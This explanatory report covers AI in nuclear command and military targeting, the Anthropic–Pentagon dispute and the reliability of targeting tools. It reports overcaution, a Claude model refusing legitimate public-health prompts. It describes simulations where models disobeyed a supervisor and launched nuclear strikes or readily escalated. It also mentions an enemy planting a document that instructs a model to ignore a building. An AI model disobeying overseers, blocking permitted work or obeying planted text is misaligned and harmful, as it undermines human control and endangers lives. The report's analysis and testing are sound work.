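In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise by nuclear powers to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. Their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promises human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing" those decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the work before a decision, which could include judging whether a warning is real. But the paper is a political statement that does not define "critical" and gives other countries no way to check whether the promise is kept.

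China and the United States agreed on a narrower point on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This is also a political statement. It matters because the two countries agree on very little about military AI, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

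The US defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This mainly protects activation, since it requires human action to carry out a decision the president has already made. The act sets no penalty, and a policy statement worded with "should" is weaker than a ban.

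American guidance issued in October 2024 with a national security memorandum on AI went further. It barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Because the guidance depended on that memorandum, a lawyer or auditor should not cite its nuclear rule as current unless a later document restates it. The 2025 act is safer to cite because a president cannot rescind a statute.

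#### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

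The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists the vote as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states abstained or voted against. So none of the seven nuclear-armed states that had accepted the principle in some form voted for the resolution.

This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because the resolution covers whole command systems, not just the decision to launch, and repeatedly refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The United States also objected to UN rules on military AI more generally. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation warned that a companion resolution on military AI in general could lead to "a global governance regime". A United Nations record of the session shows that the companion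 resolution passed by 167 to 5. The nuclear resolution drew far fewer votes, even though governments find the nuclear principle easiest to state.

In June 2026, diplomats met in Geneva for the first UN gathering on military AI and its effects on international security, as Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The UN General Assembly also put nuclear command on the agenda of its next annual session, which opened that September.

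#### The proposed American ban

The firmest of these texts is the Senate Armed Services Committee's proposal to ban AI or autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is not law, but unlike the 2025 act, it contains a prohibition. The Arms Control Association notes that members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

### The evidence behind the decision

A president could satisfy nearly all of these texts while relying heavily on a model. Suppose satellites detect several heat sources, and a model compares them with radar data and writes a one-line summary, "large attack, 94% confidence". An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take much less. After officers assess the warning and reach the president, perhaps ten minutes remain. The president reads the summary and orders a launch, knowing little else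 about the attack.

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how staff process, verify and present the information. Some of those changes could make nuclear war less likely. A model that had learned what sunlit clouds look like might have dismissed the 1983 alarm before Petrov saw it, and faster processing would give a leader more time to decide.

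Nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack, so developers would have to train and test an early-warning model on simulated ones. If the model combined satellite and radar signals, officers could also lose the benefit of two independent checks. One way to keep that benefit is to let the model help analyze each signal but require officers to see the satellite and radar results separately.

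Military planners prepare nuclear strike options long before a crisis, and a leader under pressure will probably choose from a short list of them. If a model had chosen the targets or ranked the options, the leader would be in much the same position as the commander in The Cove's case, who could only approve or reject one item on a list that others had compiled.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand tried to cover this earlier step with a proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which she introduced on 2 June 2026, but the committee left it out. The ban would have been harder to apply than a ban on AI launching weapons, because planners have used computers to match weapons to targets for decades, and an auditor would need to know which of those programs counted as AI. But without such a rule, the Senate text would allow a model to design the strike that a person then authorized.

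The 2022 promise probably covers much of this work, because warning and target planning both inform the decision. To apply it, the three governments would have to specify which actions are "critical". Deciding that a warning is real surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a model's ranking of strike options does, and a definition would be most useful there.

### Simulated nuclear crises

If models might help write the options, it matters which options they favour. Researchers have tested this in simulations, but the results depend heavily on how each simulation works.

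#### Payne's crisis games

Payne had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

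At least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This may overstate actual use, because Payne counted every action from limited nuclear use upward, including a threat of a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

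GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The finding is still especially worrying for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline.

The game also pushed players towards escalation, because it had winners and losers and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. No people played it for comparison, so the results can't show whether human leaders in the same position would have been more restrained.

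#### A benchmark with 151 scenarios

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of which were about escalation in a crisis. The models had to recommend one option from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, posed every prompt five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

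Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Recommendations to make nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the adviser was working for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias.

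The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on another 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once and received a recommendation to threaten nuclear force might not realize that asking again could produce a different answer.

The study's multiple-choice questions differ greatly from a real crisis because the models could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message to the other side. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The study also has no human answers for comparison.

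#### The same move in four languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single move in a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against one that had none and could not retaliate, and launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. Touchent posed the question in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of model, language and scenario.

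When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its side was winning easily, the rates were 40% and 0%. In the second scenario, adding an instruction to do all the analysis in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%, while an instruction to do it in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

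These launch rates do not predict what a model would recommend to a real government. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, and deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the prompt. The differences between languages are more informative, because allied staffs could easily ask the same model the same question in different languages.

#### Comparing the results

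All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, crossed Payne's tactical threshold in 64% of its games, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every scenario and language. The three figures measure different things, and the settings were not identical, but the gap is too wide for any single number to describe how readily a model recommends nuclear weapons.

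*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations with 12 models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Coded locks and the two-person rule guard well against this danger, because a model without the code or control of the keys cannot launch a real weapon. They do not protect against a model giving bad advice to the person who can order a launch. Staff who wanted a model's advice would have to ask it the same question many times, with different wording, deadlines and languages, before giving its answer any weight. They could do this in peacetime planning, but would hardly have time in the ten minutes after a warning.

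## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

Since no law requires a person to approve each conventional strike, a company that sells AI models to a military can try to set its own threshold. In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to keep such a threshold in its agreements with the Pentagon, which responded by excluding the company.

### What a supplier can enforce

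A supplier has the most power before it delivers the model. It can decline to sell, train the model to refuse some requests, or make the customer agree to a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. With commercial customers, it can also run software that checks incoming requests and blocks some of them.

Much of this power ends once the model runs on a military network. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Lin called the usage policy "a purely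 contractual limit".

A unit could connect such a model to an armed drone so that the drone attacks whenever the model labels a truck as a rocket launcher. This might break the contract, but the supplier would find out only if someone reported it. The model probably wouldn't refuse either, because it would receive the same picture and request whether its answer triggered an attack or went to an analyst for checking.

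Refusals work better when the request makes the intended use clear, as with an instruction to pick a target and fire without asking anyone. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a missile attack could lead to deaths.

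The supplier can still change the next version. Engineers cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before approving. The Pentagon may find new refusals in those tests before troops depend on the model, though no test covers every prompt.

In the case of the drone and the truck, the supplier's main protection is the contract, which works only if someone in the military knows about the clause and is willing to object.

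### The uses Anthropic accepted and refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the military usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, also listed operational planning, modelling and simulation among the Pentagon's existing uses. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

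The company refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and what the contract terms called "lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets by themselves, with people "out of the loop entirely". He objected that current models were too unreliable to run them and that proper safeguards did not exist yet. He had no objection in principle, and wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

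This puts the threshold very late in a strike. Claude could help to find the truck, nominate it and plan the attack. The two limits would not have stopped an ally's model from giving The Cove's commander a list of seven targets and ninety seconds to approve one. A weapon with a human on the loop would arguably be acceptable too, since a person could still stop it. A munition that a commander launches at "any radar in this valley for the next two hours" is harder to classify. The commander sets the target type, area and duration, but nobody takes part after launch, and Amodei's description does not settle whether that takes humans out "entirely".

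The Pentagon said it did not want the forbidden uses. DW quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute could depend on how each side defined its terms. "Human involvement" might mean that a person approves every shot or only launches the weapon. But the two sides also disagreed about whether a supplier should have any say over these uses.

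### How the dispute unfolded

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

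Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro and the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to prevent it.

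Michael also accused the company of wanting to approve operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, the worry was reasonable, because a ship's crew with 40 seconds to stop eight missiles would not have time to call. But the Pentagon would have needed to call only for a use that the contract banned, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operational decisions.

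On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply-chain risk label is for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

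The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

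### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government's technical argument changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

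On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. As Bot Mutiny reported, the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority considered it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote kill switch, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

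Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should mean deceptive acts and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern seems justified, because the majority's reasoning could apply to any supplier that trains a model to refuse a lawful military request, even if the supplier tells the Pentagon beforehand that the model will refuse.

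Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

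Neither court decided whether an autonomous weapon needs a human decision. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limits, because it is free to choose another supplier, as Lin noted.

### What other suppliers accept

Two of Anthropic's main competitors had already loosened their public policies. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

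OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked. The memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologized for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. If the layer is software that filters requests, it could block some uses that a contract can only forbid. But like a trained refusal, it could not tell whether an analyst or a drone would act on an answer about the truck.

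A company's public policy also doesn't reliably show what its military customers may do. Anthropic agreed to a policy for Pentagon work that had fewer restrictions than its commercial one, so an auditor needs to see the contract.

A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause accepts whatever threshold the law sets, and for conventional strikes the law sets no clear one. Directive 3000.09 is only policy, so a use could violate it and still be lawful. A supplier could ask to have the 2023 version of the directive written into the contract. If the contract didn't specify the version, the limit would change whenever the Pentagon rewrote the directive, as NSPM-11 has ordered it to do.

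Exceptions can also undo a limit that looks firm. On the eve of the February deadline, the Pentagon sent Anthropic wording it presented as a compromise. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

In June 2026, the White House made part of the Pentagon's position general policy. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on.

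The words about approval could apply to the whole list or only to modifying a system. The Council on Foreign Relations applies them to disabling and degrading as well. On that reading, a supplier could still deliver a model that refuses some requests, as long as the government knew about and accepted the refusals. On the stricter reading, any refusal that blocked a mission might count as preventing use, even if the government had approved it.

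Claude Gov already met much of this requirement, since Anthropic could not disable or alter a model after delivery. There are good reasons to require the same of every supplier. A company executive has no authority over a strike and may know nothing about it, so giving the executive a remote off switch would add a danger without giving any commander more control. But if the supplier cannot stop a faulty system, the military needs a reliable way to stop it.

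The memorandum gives the government more leverage by requiring agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This includes work done as a subcontractor. One refusal to sign a new term would not obviously be a repeated pattern, but the memorandum does not define the phrase. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Agencies must also speed up buying from several vendors, which makes any one of them easier to replace.

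### Who should set the limit

The case for the government rests on accountability for the use of force. Voters can remove a president, and a court can try a commander, but neither the public nor the armed forces choose a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objected to a vendor "reserving" control over lawful military uses of a product on which missions depend. Company limits would also be hard to follow if one targeting system used models from four companies, each with its own banned uses, because an officer would have to know which ban applied to which part of the software. Companies can also drop their limits whenever they like, as OpenAI and Google did, so people who want a firm rule have reason to prefer a law.

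This argument would be stronger if Congress had already set the limit. Until it does, "any lawful use" leaves most of the choice to the Pentagon.

The supplier's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess the Pentagon's military expertise. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can publish a maximum load and leave military decisions to the air force. But an air force can choose to exceed that load in an emergency, while Anthropic's terms did not give commanders that choice. A contract could treat reliability more like the load limit by requiring the Pentagon to test the model for the disputed use and record its reasons before going ahead.

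That would not satisfy a supplier that would think the use wrong no matter how well the model performed. It can decline to sell, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could then choose another supplier. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, went further in a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that the First Amendment protects a company's design choices, including a model's safeguards.

But a company has little freedom to decline if declining could ruin it. Anthropic submitted evidence in the California case that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company facing losses that large might not disclose a model's weaknesses, and the Pentagon would then discover them only when using the model.

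## Weighing evidence that a model supplies

An officer who receives a target recommendation from an AI model has to decide how much to trust it. The model's confidence score isn't enough to decide this, because the same score can be much more reliable in one district than in another.

### What Maven supplies

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, mainly puts intelligence from many sources on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024 and now uses many more.

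Some of Maven's outputs are much easier to check than others. Image models search satellite and drone pictures and draw boxes around possible targets, which an analyst can check by looking at the pictures. Another algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers for a strike, and users can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, which is mostly arithmetic on known positions. Language models answer questions about documents and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An officer can hardly check such a pattern, because nobody has time to go through all the detections.

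Officials have made few public statements about how Maven performed against Iran. In March 2026, Admiral Cooper promised that humans would keep the final decisions and praised the AI tools that sifted data for his staff. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not name the tools. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Central Command's chief technology officer had been more specific in February 2024, saying that computer vision had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, called this the US military's first public statement of this kind about individual strikes.

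Press reports go further. The Washington Post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, attributed hundreds of ranked target recommendations in Iran to Maven and Claude working together. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, which may merge the number of AI recommendations with the number of targets struck. Those numbers measure different things, since at least some of the targets came from a database analysts had compiled over many years.

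The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September. These figures show how widely the military relies on the system, but an officer most needs to know how often its recommendations were wrong, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published that error rate for Iran.

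### Gospel and Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's AI targeting systems comes from unnamed officers and the military's denials. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people. According to The Conversation's summary of the reporting, a third tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerts the military when a marked person goes home.

The main account of Lavender is Abraham's (2024) investigation, *‘Lavender’*, for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the Gaza war told Abraham that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About 10% of its identifications were wrong. Officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

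The Israeli military disputed this. In a reply printed by The Guardian (2024), *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military said analysts must examine each target independently.

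The two accounts agree that software combines intelligence about people and that analysts work from the result. They disagree about what the analysts did next, and records of how long each review took and what the reviewer opened would do much to settle that disagreement. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli tools, including these three, and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

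The 10% figure is the share of marked people whom Lavender got wrong, not the share of innocent people it marked. According to Abraham, it came from a manual check of several hundred marked people, about 90% of whom had links to Hamas. If the figure held for the whole list of 37,000 possible targets, 3,700 of them were mistakes. That is fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, so an error rate that seems very low across the population can still put thousands of people on the list by mistake.

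The check also measured links to Hamas, which ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed wing. A link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target, so more than 10% of the people on the list could have been unlawful targets.

### How often a flag is right

When software searches a large population for a small group, many of the people it flags can be outside that group, even if its error rate is low. In an invented example, a model screens 1,000 fighters and 99,000 civilians. It flags 90% of the fighters, or 900 people, and only 1% of the civilians, or 990 people. Of the 1,890 people flagged, only 48% are fighters.

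The base rate is the share of the population that really belongs to the group. The table keeps the model the same and changes only the base rate.

| Fighters among the 100,000 | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |

In every row, a supplier could truthfully describe this model as 99% accurate on civilians. An officer who takes that figure as the chance that the flagged person is a fighter will be badly wrong in the first two rows.

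Nobody knows the base rate exactly, least of all in a war, but analysts can estimate a range. If they think that between 1% and 5% of the people in a district are fighters, they should tell the commander that a flag is right between 48% and 83% of the time, rather than give a single score that hides the uncertainty.

Engineers can make the model stricter. Suppose the stricter version flags 70% of fighters and 0.1% of civilians. In a population of 100,000 where 1% are fighters, it flags 700 fighters and 99 civilians, so about 88% of its flags are correct. But the stricter version misses 300 fighters, while the old one missed 100. A military that wants more targets can make the model less strict. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender's numbers kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Every such change alters the error rate, so an officer can learn little about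 the new list from a test done before the change.

### When a second source helps

Armed forces don't normally act on one source, and a good second source makes a large difference. Suppose an informant in the district correctly names half of the fighters and wrongly names 5% of the civilians, so a fighter is ten times as likely as a civilian to be named. Of the people the model flagged, the informant names 450 fighters and about 50 civilians. About 90% of the people whom both sources identify are therefore fighters, compared with 48% of everyone the model flagged.

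This calculation is quicker with odds. The model's flag gives odds of 900 to 990, or about 0.9 to 1. Multiplying by ten gives about 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

But the multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent, which here means that the informant is no more likely to name a flagged civilian than any other civilian. Suppose the second source is instead a team of analysts who study the same phone records as the model. Civilians whose calls looked suspicious to the model will often look suspicious to the analysts too. If the analysts still confirm half of the flagged fighters, but also 40% of the flagged civilians, 450 fighters and 396 civilians remain. Their confirmation then raises the chance that a flagged person is a fighter only from 48% to 53%. If the analysts reproduced the model's reasoning, they would confirm everyone it flagged, and the chance would stay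 at 48%.

In a target file, all of these cases can look like two sources in agreement. Abraham's sources described people whom Lavender had flagged because they used a phone that once belonged to a Hamas operative. An analyst who looked up that phone's history would find the operative's old contacts and could easily mistake them for confirmation. Analysts can avoid this by tracing each report back to the original observation and counting observations instead of reports.

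A second check can also be independent but weak, like the reported 20-second check for whether a target was a man. If half of the 990 wrongly flagged civilians were women, removing them would raise the chance that a flag was correct from 48% to 65%. If the model had flagged mostly men, the check would raise that chance very little.

Some strikes depend on several outputs all being right. Suppose one system identifies a person correctly 90% of the time and another correctly places that person in a particular house 90% of the time (the second figure is invented). If their errors are unrelated, both systems are right only 81% of the time, so nearly one strike in five would be a mistake even though each score looks respectable on its own.

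### What a confidence score means

The Cove's commander saw a confidence score of 0.94. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 94 of every 100 recommendations scored 0.94 would be correct. To check this, analysts collect past recommendations with scores close to 0.94, find out what was really there, and count how many were correct. If only 70 of 100 were correct, the staff can display 0.70 instead of 0.94.

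The hard part of calibrating a model's scores is finding out what was really at each site. A strike may leave only rubble, and nobody investigates most of the sites that the military decided not to hit. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Without those checks, nobody can tell how often the model is right when it gives a score of 0.94.

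A model can also stop being calibrated without anyone changing it. In the example of the 100,000 people, engineers in a district where 5% are fighters would find that 83% of flags were right, and might set the display to 0.83. In a neighbouring district where 1% are fighters, the screen would still show 0.83, but only 48% of the flags would be right.

An officer also needs to know what a model's probability refers to. A 94% chance that a truck carries a rocket launcher doesn't establish how likely it is that attacking the truck is lawful, which also depends on who is standing next to it. Similarly, a model can correctly match a building to a naval facility in a database even if the navy moved out ten years ago.

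#### Unfamiliar conditions

Models do best on data that resembles what their developers trained them on. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since then, so these figures are out of date. The drop still matters because an officer who knew only the overall figure would have expected about twice the accuracy that Maven had in bad weather.

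A model's confidence score may stay high even when its accuracy falls. An image model that has never seen a particular kind of farm machine may label it a launcher with high confidence, because "launcher" is the closest match among its labels. Testers can check for this by including objects that belong to none of the model's categories, since a test set of only launchers and ordinary trucks would not reveal the problem.

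#### Deception

Unlike bad weather, an enemy can deliberately exploit a model's weaknesses. The simplest deception is to hide. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage mostly makes the attacker miss opportunities to strike, but decoys are worse because they draw fire.

Suppose an enemy has 10 real launchers and builds 90 wooden ones, and an image model labels 95% of both kinds as launchers. Only about one in ten of those labels will be right, even though the model may have scored 95% in every test. A second source that works differently can help identify the decoys. For example, a wooden launcher that looks real in a photograph may appear cold to a heat sensor when a real one's engine would be warm, although the enemy could defeat this check by putting a heater in the decoy.

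Enemies can use decoys to get civilians killed as well as to waste missiles. For example, fighters who learn that a system tracks phones can give theirs to other people. Enemies can also exploit the outside text that language models read. They could plant a document containing an instruction to ignore a certain building, and models sometimes follow such instructions. Testers can't estimate these risks by averaging over past cases, because the enemy will look for the case the model handles worst. Directive 3000.09 requires testing weapons against such tricks, but doesn't require it for software that compiles a target list.

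### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The United States has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base, but it has not formally accepted responsibility. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November, so the account below relies mainly on what officials told journalists.

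The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two by 2016. Satellite images showed three newly opened public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls that were now pink and blue. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Defense Intelligence Agency's label still marked it as a military target when the file reached Central Command.

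This is a problem of provenance, the record of where information came from, how old it is and who last checked it. A target that an analyst confirmed yesterday can have the same symbol on a map as one that nobody has examined for years. The main American target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

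The imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old, but its age may not explain the whole mistake. CCTV (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, relayed an American report that commercial images from 2018 already showed the bright walls and a football pitch. Someone who looked closely at an image from that period might well have recognized a school.

Some of the provenance did reach the people deciding. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relayed CNN's finding that the platform for developing targets had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. According to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", so showing the age of intelligence offers no protection if commanders can dismiss the alert.

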